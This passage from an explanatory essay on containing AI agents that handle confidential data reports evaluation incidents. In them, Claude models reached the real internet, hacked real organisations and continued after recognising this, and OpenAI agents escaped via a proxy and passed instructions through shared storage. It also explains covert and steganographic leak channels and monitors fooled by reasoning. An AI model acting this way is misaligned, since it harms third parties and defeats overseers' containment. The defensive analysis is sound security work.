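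None of these steps proves that a file is harmless. A genuine signature on a drug reference doesn't rule out a hidden instruction in one of its articles. Files in some older formats for model weights can run code when a program opens them, so many developers now use safetensors, which stores only the numbers and a description of them. A malicious file that gets through could distort the assistant's advice or damage records, though it couldn't send the records out by itself.

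The clinic also has to get results out of the system, such as letters to insurers. The more freely it exports files, the less the air gap protects its data. Printing each letter and having someone read it before it goes out is slow but easy to understand. An export station that accepts only short plain-text files is faster, and it blocks images and spreadsheets, which could hide large amounts of data. The clinic should wipe or destroy import drives rather than take them back to a connected computer, because a drive that travels both ways can carry data out as well as in.

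### Classified networks, disconnected clouds and private connections

Governments already run language models without internet access. In May 2024, Microsoft made GPT-4 available to US intelligence agencies in a cloud cut off from the internet. About 10,000 people could in principle use it. The model could read their files but didn't learn from them, so it met Lampson's condition that a confined program must have no memory. In November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon's cloud division announced a version of Claude on a system accredited for information classified up to secret. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for scientists at three nuclear weapons laboratories. Venado later moved to a classified network.

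Organisations can also buy a disconnected cloud. The air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud runs on servers that the customer keeps on its own premises, and it never needs a connection to Google or the internet, even for maintenance. Google made its Gemini models generally available on it in August 2025. Google also sells a portable version in a rugged case, with smaller models for tasks such as translation and reading scanned text.

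These systems are physically separate from the internet, but most are still connected to some other network, and only standalone machines have no network connection. A classified network can have many thousands of users, and a model on it could leak confidential information to any of them.

Some similar-sounding arrangements leave the system connected. Amazon's customers can reach the models on its Bedrock service through a private connection, which keeps their requests off the public internet, but Amazon's machines still receive the full context. Running an open-weight model on the clinic's own server removes the need for an outside provider, but if the server is on the ordinary office network, an injected instruction may still be able to make the system send a record anywhere the firewall allows.

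| Arrangement | Connected to the internet? | Who could still receive confidential data |
|---|---|---|
| Model on a standalone machine | No | People who use the machine or handle its drives |
| Disconnected cloud on the customer's premises | No | Anyone on the customer's internal network |
| Model on a classified network | No | Other users of that network |
| Open-weight model on the office network | Usually | Any destination the firewall permits |
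| Provider's model over a private connection | Not by that route | The provider |

### Tests that were online by mistake

AI companies test how well their models can break into computers, partly to decide what safeguards to add before release. In a common exercise called capture the flag, the model has to find hidden information on a machine in a made-up company's network. The network is supposed to be sealed off from outside systems so that the model can attack only the test machines.

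In four incidents, Claude models reached the real internet during tests and broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic disclosed three of them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and another in September. Irregular, a company that builds tests for AI developers, ran the environments. The models were told in every prompt that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open without either of them knowing.

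| Model | Runs | What happened | Did the model stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into third parties' systems | No, after failing to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a company that shared its fictional target's name | No |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran | No |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into a company's application | Yes, on concluding that it was real |

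The models could reach outside systems without escaping any confinement. In the most damaging case, Opus 4.7 obtained login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the company was real but carried on.

The statement that there was no internet access itself did some harm, because when the models came across real systems, they tended to explain them as part of the simulation. Mythos 5 took the date on the machines, 2026, as proof that somebody had staged the environment.

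Anthropic kept these tests on machines with no access to its customers' data, so the incidents weren't leaks from Anthropic. A clinic that made the same mistake would be worse off, because its supposedly sealed machine would hold patient records. Staff who thought the machine had no outside connection might also have relaxed other limits, such as the number of records the assistant can open in one conversation.

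### A review that missed a case

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, only after OpenAI had disclosed a breakout of its own on 21 July. It halted all its cybersecurity tests the same day and had found three incidents by 24 July. The earliest dated from April, so an open connection had gone unnoticed for about three months. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything either.

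The review covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real system. Anthropic explained in September that the review was incomplete because an AI agent searching for the relevant transcripts had missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator, and found the Opus 4.6 incident, which had gone undetected since January.

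Anthropic first searched the runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. Mistaken beliefs about which runs had that access were the original problem, so this search could have missed incidents. A wider search relied less on those beliefs and covered roughly 481 million transcripts, including tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet contact, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

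If a connection went unnoticed for three months, the clinic would run about 18,000 tasks in that time, at its rate of 200 a day, and any of them could leak a record. Testing for a connection every morning would limit that number to 200.

Anthropic also changed its account of the models' behaviour. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the models had mostly done what they were asked under a false belief. By September, it had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue, and that it had been wrong to make strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. When researchers edited Mythos 5's transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model still went ahead, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

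Newer models behave better, but not well enough to make isolation unnecessary. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well these figures carry over to real systems, but it believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. That is hard to dispute, since no model can break into a company's systems without a connection to them.

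### How to test an air gap

Anthropic admitted that it had been relying largely on how the environment was configured as its single layer of defence. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes the fixes. The company moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger sandboxes and built a classifier to detect unexpected internet access or attempts to probe the environment. If the classifier flags an action, the software blocks it before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

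Anthropic also wrote rules for outside testers and follows them itself. The test environment should have no internet access by default, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the test environment that might be false. Before a long series of runs, they should have the model look for weaknesses in its own sandbox and then try to escape, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox.

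The rules still permit one connection, to the servers that run the model. They also allow some evaluations to use the internet if Anthropic and the tester can reliably stop a model that exceeds its limits. The UK's AI Security Institute reported its own incident on 4 August, but isolation hadn't failed, because its testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

To adapt these rules for a machine that should have no connection at all, the clinic could begin with the hardware. Besides its network cable, a computer may have Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or a mobile modem, and many servers have a separate port that lets an administrator control them remotely even when they are switched off. The clinic should remove all of these or disable them in hardware, because a software setting that turns Wi-Fi off can also turn it back on.

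It would then run a test program like the one suggested earlier for sandboxes, which would also try to contact a server directly by its IP address, over both IPv4 and IPv6. The test should include domain lookups, which are easy to forget. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, writes that OpenAI had just paused training runs of its latest internal model after catching an agent that used domain lookups to reach an outside chatbot.

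A test from the inside covers only the routes that someone thought to try, so the clinic should also check from the outside by recording any traffic from the machine that reaches the building's router. A properly isolated machine sends none, so any traffic means the isolation has failed. The clinic should repeat both tests after every repair, update or office move, because someone is likely to plug something in at those times.

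Another advantage of counting network traffic over monitoring what the model writes is that the model's arguments can't change the count. When Anthropic tried its new monitors on the old transcripts, the ones that read a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning convinced the monitor that nothing was real. Anthropic's new live monitors did catch this behaviour reliably.

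### Leaks that need no network

Even if the clinic passes every test, data can still leave with the people who use the system, on the drives they carry, and through side effects of the machine's operation.

People are the main route by which information can still leave an isolated system. Anyone who reads an answer can remember it, copy it down or photograph the screen, and neither an air gap nor a permission check can prevent this.

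A clinic that disables its network sockets but leaves its USB ports working has done little to stop an insider, who can carry far more on a drive than anyone could copy by hand. In 2010, Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst with a valid login, copied about 250,000 diplomatic cables from a classified network onto discs and took them out of the building. The network had no connection to the internet. Carrying a one-terabyte drive across the road in ten minutes moves data at an average of about 13 billion bits per second, faster than most office internet connections.

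A compromised model can also hide information in text that people are supposed to send out. Suppose the assistant writes a 500-word letter to an insurer, and about once every 20 words it can choose between two phrases that mean the same thing. Those 25 choices can carry 25 hidden bits. Sixteen bits are enough to number all forty thousand patients, and the other nine can single out one of 512 diagnoses. The letter would look ordinary to the doctor who approves it. The recipient would need to know the code, but an attacker who planted the instruction in a referral could have specified it there. Using a fixed template in which the software fills in the date would remove these choices, and so would having a member of staff write the letter in their own words.

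Covert channels, such as the timing effects in Lampson's note, are much slower. If a channel carries r bits per second, sending n bits takes

t = n / r

seconds. At 1 bit per second, a 256-bit encryption key takes 256 seconds, a little over four minutes. A megabyte is 8 million bits, which takes about 93 days.

| What leaks | Size in bits | At 1 bit per second | At 100 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
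| Whether one patient has HIV | 1 | 1 second | 0.01 seconds |
| An encryption key | 256 | 4 minutes | 3 seconds |
| The numbers of 120 patients with HIV | 1,920 | 32 minutes | 19 seconds |
| A 1-megabyte file | 8 million | 93 days | 22 hours |
| Forty thousand records of 1 megabyte each | 320 billion | about 10,000 years | about 100 years |

The US Department of Defense similarly judged channels by their speed in its 1985 criteria for trusted computer systems, known as the Orange Book. It considered channels slower than 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings and called anything above 100 bits per second high. A channel slow enough to be acceptable would be too slow for copying the clinic's whole database. But a thief who already had an encrypted backup would need only the key, which could leak through such a channel in four minutes and open all forty thousand records. As Schroeder de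 Witt argued about single bits, the size of a leak is a poor guide to the harm.

Real channels are also noisy, which slows them down. If the receiver misreads each bit with probability e, and the errors are independent, the most that the channel can reliably carry is

C = r(1 − H(e)), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

If one bit in ten is wrong, H(e) is about 0.47, so a channel that sends 1 bit per second reliably carries about 0.53 bits per second. Leaking the key would then take at least eight minutes. An operator can therefore slow a leak, but not stop it, by adding noise, for example by varying the delay before each answer.

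The sender also needs a receiver. On a shared machine, this could be another user's program. On a standalone machine, it would have to be a device close enough to detect some physical effect. Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University have sent signals between unconnected computers using heat, at up to 8 bits an hour, and fan noise, at up to 900 bits an hour. At those rates, sending the key would take 32 hours by heat or about 17 minutes by fan noise. Both methods require malicious software on the isolated machine and equipment nearby, and anyone who could place that equipment could probably photograph the screen. An intelligence agency has to worry about such attacks, but a clinic would do better to spend its money on locking the room and controlling its drives.

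### Whether sandboxing is enough

Few organisations cut every connection, because the work usually seems to need one. OpenAI's test environments permitted only one outside connection, a proxy that supplied software packages. In an incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, its agents used that proxy to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The exception for software packages creates a risk, though it probably looked harmless because programmers download packages routinely. A proxy has to process requests that the agent writes, and the agent can use those requests to try to exploit the proxy. A clinic can avoid this risk by having staff choose the update files and bring them in, so that the isolated machine never makes a request, but it would have to wait longer for each update.

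At the end of September, Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, discussed whether sandboxes can contain such agents. By then, commentators had blamed OpenAI's particular sandbox, sandboxes in general, and the agents. Green says he is mostly refereeing other people's arguments.

The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, blamed the sandbox. He thinks that even an open-weight model from 2025, with suitable tools, could have done the same, and that people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI had better sandboxes. Green's account of the company's response partly supports this view. In late May, an internal team saw an agent posting messages through the proxy, but the company acted only in early July, when the agents' traffic crashed the proxy. OpenAI then rebuilt the machine without fixing a flaw in its operating system that had been public for weeks.

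If Ptacek is right, a well-built sandbox might have been enough. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, is more pessimistic about ordinary virtual machines, the usual way to build one. He quotes an experiment published by the security company Trail of Bits, in which GPT 5.6-Cyber, a model with strong hacking skills, broke out of them. The experimenter had suspected that it would and became certain after seeing how, and how often, it succeeded. The experimenter concluded that these machines have too many features that can be attacked, and that even a virtual display adds some.

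These two views are compatible, because OpenAI's sandbox could have been poor and a standard one could still be inadequate. Neither is an argument against physical disconnection. An agent that breaks out of a virtual machine on a standalone computer can't reach other computers, but it can reach everything stored on that one, so the clinic should still keep any records the assistant doesn't need off that machine.

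Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that the AI safety community has largely treated the incidents as a crisis of alignment, which puts more weight on the agents' behaviour. They propose a middle ground between that community's view and the cybersecurity community's. Anthropic also combines the two after its own incidents. It expects isolation to be only one of several necessary layers and wants Claude to behave well when the others fail. For a clinic that can't retrain the model, the practical question is how many other layers it has.

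Green's most useful point for confidential data is that agents in separate sandboxes can still communicate through a resource they share. OpenAI's agents ran in separate sandboxes but shared a store of downloaded packages, where they discovered they could leave each other instructions. The agents that found the instructions changed what they did. Green argues that email, Slack or shared documents could also carry instructions between agents in ordinary use, and that this would be enough for a worm, an attack that copies itself from one agent to the next. OpenAI has published evidence that models will pass on such instructions, although Green knew of no case outside the laboratory.

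The shared store was what Lampson called a storage channel. The clinic would create one if it split its assistant into one agent that reads records and another that searches the web, and let both save notes in the same folder. The web agent could copy an instruction from a web page into the folder, and the records agent could respond by saving a diagnosis there for the web agent to read. Having the doctor type the drug names by hand prevents this only if the two agents share nothing else.

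On a fully disconnected network, an instruction hidden in a scanned referral letter could still spread from the agent that files letters to the one that books appointments. It could change bookings or notes. A record could get out only if the instruction reached an agent whose output leaves the building, such as the one that drafts letters to insurers.

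## What restrictions cost and how to choose among them

Disconnecting the clinic's assistant would stop records from leaving over a network, but doctors would lose web searches and staff would have to carry in every update by hand. Other restrictions are less disruptive, and one has saved its users time. To choose among them, the clinic needs to know what each one would prevent staff from doing and roughly how many records it would protect.

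### Lost functions and maintenance

The most obvious drawback of restrictions is that the assistant can no longer do some of its work. Lockdown Mode turns off many of ChatGPT's features and may show a doctor an outdated page, and agents using FlowSeal delivered only about a third of the records they should have. A restriction that greatly hinders one task can have no effect on another. An assistant that only moves appointments doesn't need the web, so the clinic can block web access for that task without losing anything.

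Restrictions also take work to set up and maintain. Claude Code has a built-in sandbox, but according to Anthropic's documentation, it covers only the commands that the agent runs. The agent's file tools, its connectors to other services and any scripts that start automatically still run directly on the user's computer. To restrict those as well, an organisation has to run the whole program in a container or virtual machine, which it then has to maintain.

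Maintenance problems can lead a company to loosen a restriction. Anthropic originally ran Claude Cowork's local connectors inside the virtual machine. Updates to the virtual machine could break them, staff found them harder to audit there, and some needed to reach other programs on the user's computer, such as databases. Anthropic moved the connectors outside it, so administrators must now decide which ones to trust, as they do with any other software.

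The software that enforces a restriction can also have bugs. Across Anthropic's products, the standard isolation software worked, but the parts Anthropic wrote itself failed, including the proxy that enforced Cowork's allowlist. A clinic with one IT technician should probably buy a widely used product, even if a custom one would fit its work better.

### Reduced visibility for security staff

Many companies install endpoint detection and response software, which monitors the programs on each computer for signs of an attack. This software can't monitor activity inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine, which it detects only as a single process. If the agent began reading every file in its folder at night, the security team might not find out until someone exported the logs.

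This loss of visibility is a serious problem for organisations whose own rules require live monitoring, and Anthropic advises anyone building a similar product to plan for it early. A proxy outside the virtual machine can still record each network request, but it can't show what the agent did with files that never left the machine.

David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model reads and writes. An attacker usually has to refine an attack, so a run of failed tool calls can give early warning. But full logs of the clinic's assistant would contain patient records, and the clinic would have to protect those copies as carefully as the originals.

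### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

Claude Code originally asked the user before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. With the sandbox on, it can run commands without asking as long as they stay within the permitted folder and websites, and it asks before going further. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that this cut permission prompts by 84 per cent in the company's internal use. This shows that a restriction can make an agent more convenient to use, although the figure comes from one company and doesn't measure how many leaks the sandbox prevented.

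The approval prompts were themselves a form of protection. Human approval doesn't depend on the model's compliance, and unlike a fixed restriction it can allow for circumstances nobody foresaw, but it requires a person to pay attention. Users of Claude Code approved about 93 per cent of prompts, which doesn't prove they were careless, since most requests were presumably harmless. A better test would be the share of harmful requests that users approved, but Anthropic gives no figure. It does say that people paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them, and that this approval fatigue appeared within weeks of launch.

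Frequent approval requests give people little reason to stay alert. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful. Someone who approves everything unread is right 9,999 times out of 10,000 and saves a few seconds each time. They may never learn about the one mistake, because a leak often leaves no sign.

At 6.7 requests per task, the rate for the unrestricted sandbox in the Flowsh experiment, the clinic's 200 daily tasks would produce 1,340 requests. Spending ten seconds on each would take nearly four hours a day, compared with 40 minutes with Flowsh.

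Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They seem to watch its overall direction instead of checking each step. This may suit programming, where a person can usually undo a mistake, but it works badly for confidential data because a single request can send out a record before anyone has time to interrupt.

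Asking a person to approve a request is more useful when it happens rarely and the person can judge what is on the screen. A doctor can't evaluate an encoded command, but can easily answer "Send the date 14 March to this insurer?" The software should display the text and recipient from the request itself, since a compromised model could describe the request falsely. It should also ask only in unusual cases, such as when the clinic has never written to the recipient. Even a careful reader will miss some leaks, as Alice did when a meeting's date encoded her project's revenue.

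A classifier can handle some approvals instead. Claude Code's automatic mode wrongly blocks only about 0.4 per cent of harmless commands. But it misses some overeager actions, so Anthropic recommends it as an extra layer inside a sandbox, not as a replacement for one.

### Estimating how many records could leak

To compare restrictions, the clinic can estimate how many records attackers would obtain in an average year:

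E = N × p × r × R.

Here N is the number of times a year the assistant reads a hostile instruction, p is the chance that the model follows it, r is the chance that a route to the attacker is open, and R is the number of records the assistant can reach during the task. The formula assumes the worst case, in which a successful attack takes all of those records.

Consider a hospital group with a million patient records, whose assistant reads 200 hostile instructions a year and follows 0.1 per cent of them.

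| Restriction | N | p | r | R | Expected records exposed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0.001 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Each task can reach only 50 records | 200 | 0.001 | 1 | 50 | 10 |
| 50 records per task, and 95 per cent of routes closed | 200 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 50 | 0.5 |

These inputs are invented except the 0.1 per cent, which is roughly the rate Anthropic measured for single attempts on Claude Opus 4.7. That rate comes from a benchmark, so it may not apply to a hospital.

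The averages don't show how uneven the losses would be. With no restrictions, the hospital group has an 18 per cent chance of at least one successful attack in a year, and one attack could expose all one million records. It would lose nothing in most years, so its managers might think it had no problem. With both restrictions, it would lose 50 records about once a century.

Better models reduce p, but here the limit on records reduces the expected loss far more. A model that resists attacks five times as well would cut the expected loss from 200,000 records to 40,000. Cutting it to 10 without any restrictions would require p to fall 20,000-fold, to one in 20 million. The limit might barely affect the hospital group's routine bookings, although it would rule out research that compares thousands of patients.

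Multiplying averages in this way is valid only if the factors are independent. For example, attacks that fool the model must be no more likely than others to find an open route. A capable attacker can break this assumption by planning both how to fool the model and how to get the data out. In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, one prompt worked in 24 of 25 runs, and in the Cowork leak the files went out through an address the product could not work without.

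Suppose one of the 200 hostile instructions combines a prompt that works 96 per cent of the time (p = 0.96) with a route that is certainly open (r = 1). That instruction adds 48 records to the expected loss, and the other 199 together add about 0.5. If the hospital group averaged p and r separately over all 200 instructions and then multiplied the averages, it would expect to lose about 3 records instead of about 48.5.

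One weakness in the sandbox can also raise several factors at once. Anthropic points out that an agent with unrestricted file access could easily escape the sandbox and gain network access, which would increase both r and R. An organisation should therefore be wary of multiplying the success rates of protections that run on the same machine or that the same person configured.

The estimate also leaves out leaks that happen without an attacker. The hospital group could calculate those separately, using the number of ordinary tasks for N and the rate of oversharing for p. The estimate also treats all leaked records as equally harmful, though a leaked HIV diagnosis usually matters more than a leaked appointment time.

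### Meta's Rule of Two

An organisation that can't estimate these numbers can use a simpler test. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties of an agent:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

Meta says an agent should have no more than two of these three within a session until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection. If a task requires all three, it needs supervision by a person or another reliable check.

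Meta took the idea from Willison's lethal trifecta and from a rule for the Chromium browser. Since 2019, the Chromium rule has allowed code to combine at most two of these three: untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege (Willison, 2025, in *Chromium Docs*).

Applied to the clinic, the rule gives these results:

| Task | A | B | C | Can the assistant work unsupervised? |
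|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web for a drug the doctor names, with no access to records | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Check a record against a drug reference on the clinic's own machine | Yes, from letters in the record | Yes | No | Yes |
| Open a record and search the web | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Move an appointment using only fields the clinic has checked | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Move an appointment after reading a patient's email | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

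The clinic's original assistant fails the test because it has all three properties, as it did with the lethal trifecta. Meta's example of a travel assistant suggests a fix. That assistant reads the web and knows the user's private details, so Meta restricts C by having a person confirm each booking and letting the assistant open only web addresses from a trusted source, not ones it has written itself. The clinic's assistant could likewise open only addresses listed in the drug reference's own index.

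Meta also allows an agent to change its properties during a session. The agent can start by searching the web without private data, and the software can then permanently cut off its communication and give it access to the internal systems. Similarly, the clinic could close the network connection before loading a patient's record.

The last row of the table would cause the clinic the most trouble, because patients email about appointments all day. If the receptionist had to approve every change, approval fatigue would soon follow. Evoke Security (2025), a company that works on securing agents, objects that keeping A and B and having a person check the agent's actions shifts the burden to the user, "which we know fails". The company has products to sell, but the objection is reasonable. The clinic could address this objection by having ordinary software check that the email has produced only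 a date and a free slot for that patient.

Other critics objected to Meta's original diagram, which marked every pair of properties as safe, because an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do damage without seeing any private data. Meta replaced "safe" with "lower risk". It also defines B to include access to any sensitive system, so an agent without B shouldn't be able to change anything important.

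An agent can also follow Meta's rule and still leak data, because leaks that can happen without the full lethal trifecta can also happen without all three of Meta's properties. Meta says the rule doesn't cover an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges, and that developers still need to apply least privilege.

Willison nevertheless called the rule the best practical advice available in November 2025, based partly on a paper by 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, using attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although the original tests of most defences had found attack success rates close to zero. Participants in a 500-person competition defeated all 12. Models have improved since then,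 but the rule has the advantage that a developer can check whether a system follows it without measuring the model.

### What official guidance recommends

The guidance mostly recommends using software outside the model to control access to data, but recommendations differ on how much confidential data an agent should handle.

OWASP, an open community that publishes security guidance, lists the ten most serious risks for applications built on language models. One entry, *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. The prompt shouldn't contain passwords or descriptions of users' permissions. An attacker who never sees the prompt can still work out many of its rules from the system's answers to questions. The clinic can keep in the prompt its instruction about the staff who treat patients, but other software must control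 who may open a record.

OWASP (2026) published a new edition in August that draws on thousands of real incidents. It renamed that entry "Hidden Context Exposure", and SecureFlag says the entry now covers all hidden context. Developers should assume that users can discover anything in the context, including, in the clinic's case, a record the assistant has opened but not mentioned. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection still ranks first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and "excessive agency", which means giving an agent too much power. In the OWASP (2026) announcement, the list's founder, Steve Wilson, says that security should be designed on the assumption that AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled".

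David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre endorses a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. After the clinic's assistant reads a patient's email, it could open only what that patient may see. The rule would stop a stranger's email from getting the assistant to open other people's records, but it would be hard to follow for a chart full of letters from outside doctors, most of whom have no right to read the rest of it. David C says that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

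Joint guidance from six government agencies goes further. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced it on 1 May with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), says that organisations should never give agents broad access to sensitive data and should use them only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this would bar the clinic's assistant from patient records. But the guidance also explains how to protect agents with high privileges, by issuing credentials only when needed and requiring human approval for actions such as outgoing network connections. The agencies evidently expect some organisations to give agents more access than the main recommendation allows.

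The agencies also say that the people who design or run the system should decide when it needs human approval, because an agent that makes this decision itself could skip the step. Organisations should give the agent little access at first, expand it as the agent proves reliable, and reduce it again after failures. For repetitive work, the agencies suggest considering whether a simpler tool would do. An online booking form, for instance, can move an appointment without the risk of prompt injection.

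The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been slower to produce detailed rules for agents. *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (Waters, 2025) reported that in August 2025 NIST announced a plan to adapt SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, to AI systems. The additions would include least privilege for agents. *The NIST AI Agent Standards Initiative* (Vaughan, 2026) reported in June that NIST expected to publish them between late 2026 and 2027. It also reported that in NIST's own tests of agents, attacks succeeded 57 per cent of the time at first and 80 per cent when the testers had 25 attempts. An organisation that tests its agent only once could easily overestimate its security.

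Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises companies' submissions to NIST. Perplexity, CrowdStrike, Elastic and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, all argued for at least one safeguard outside the model that enforces fixed rules rather than relying on probabilities. The Forum's support is notable because its members build the models and have the most to gain if customers trust them.

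### How strict the restrictions should be

Anthropic recommends designing restrictions first and then adding training and instructions, because the chance of failure has fallen while the possible damage has grown. A year before it published this advice, the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access is now routine. In the formula, if p falls to a fifth and R grows tenfold, the expected loss doubles. Anthropic also argues that a firm boundary lets people supervise less, because an agent that can reach very little can run unattended.

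OpenAI designed Lockdown Mode for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. Personal users can now switch it on, but OpenAI says most users don't need it. The case for keeping it optional is that few people hold data that a determined attacker wants, while everyone would lose the disabled features if it were mandatory. If 0.1 per cent of hostile instructions succeed, someone with 1,000 private documents who meets one such instruction a year has a one-in-a-thousand chance of having them stolen that year. Many people would accept that risk in exchange for live web access, but a provider with 100 million such users should expect 100,000 thefts a year.

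The sensitivity of the data and the number of people it concerns are better reasons to choose a strict setting than how well known the organisation is. A small, little-known clinic still holds confidential information about its patients, who haven't agreed to the risk of it being exposed. OpenAI seems to recognise this to some extent, since it offers Lockdown Mode to healthcare customers.

OpenAI also expects to relax some precautions. It labels certain network features "Elevated Risk" and plans to remove the labels once safeguards have improved enough. Meta's rule likewise applies only until models can reliably resist prompt injection. Relaxing restrictions makes sense for prompt injection, because a restriction makes the system less useful every day but prevents fewer leaks as p falls. However, it is hard to know when p has fallen far enough, since the defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*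 looked nearly perfect until someone adapted an attack to them.

Better resistance to injection also doesn't stop authorized users from misusing their access, and it may not reduce oversharing. As models improve, the clinic could start by dropping the most burdensome restrictions that exist mainly to stop injected instructions, such as approval for every routine change to an appointment. It would have little reason to give the booking agent access to psychotherapy notes, however good the model became, because moving an appointment doesn't require them.
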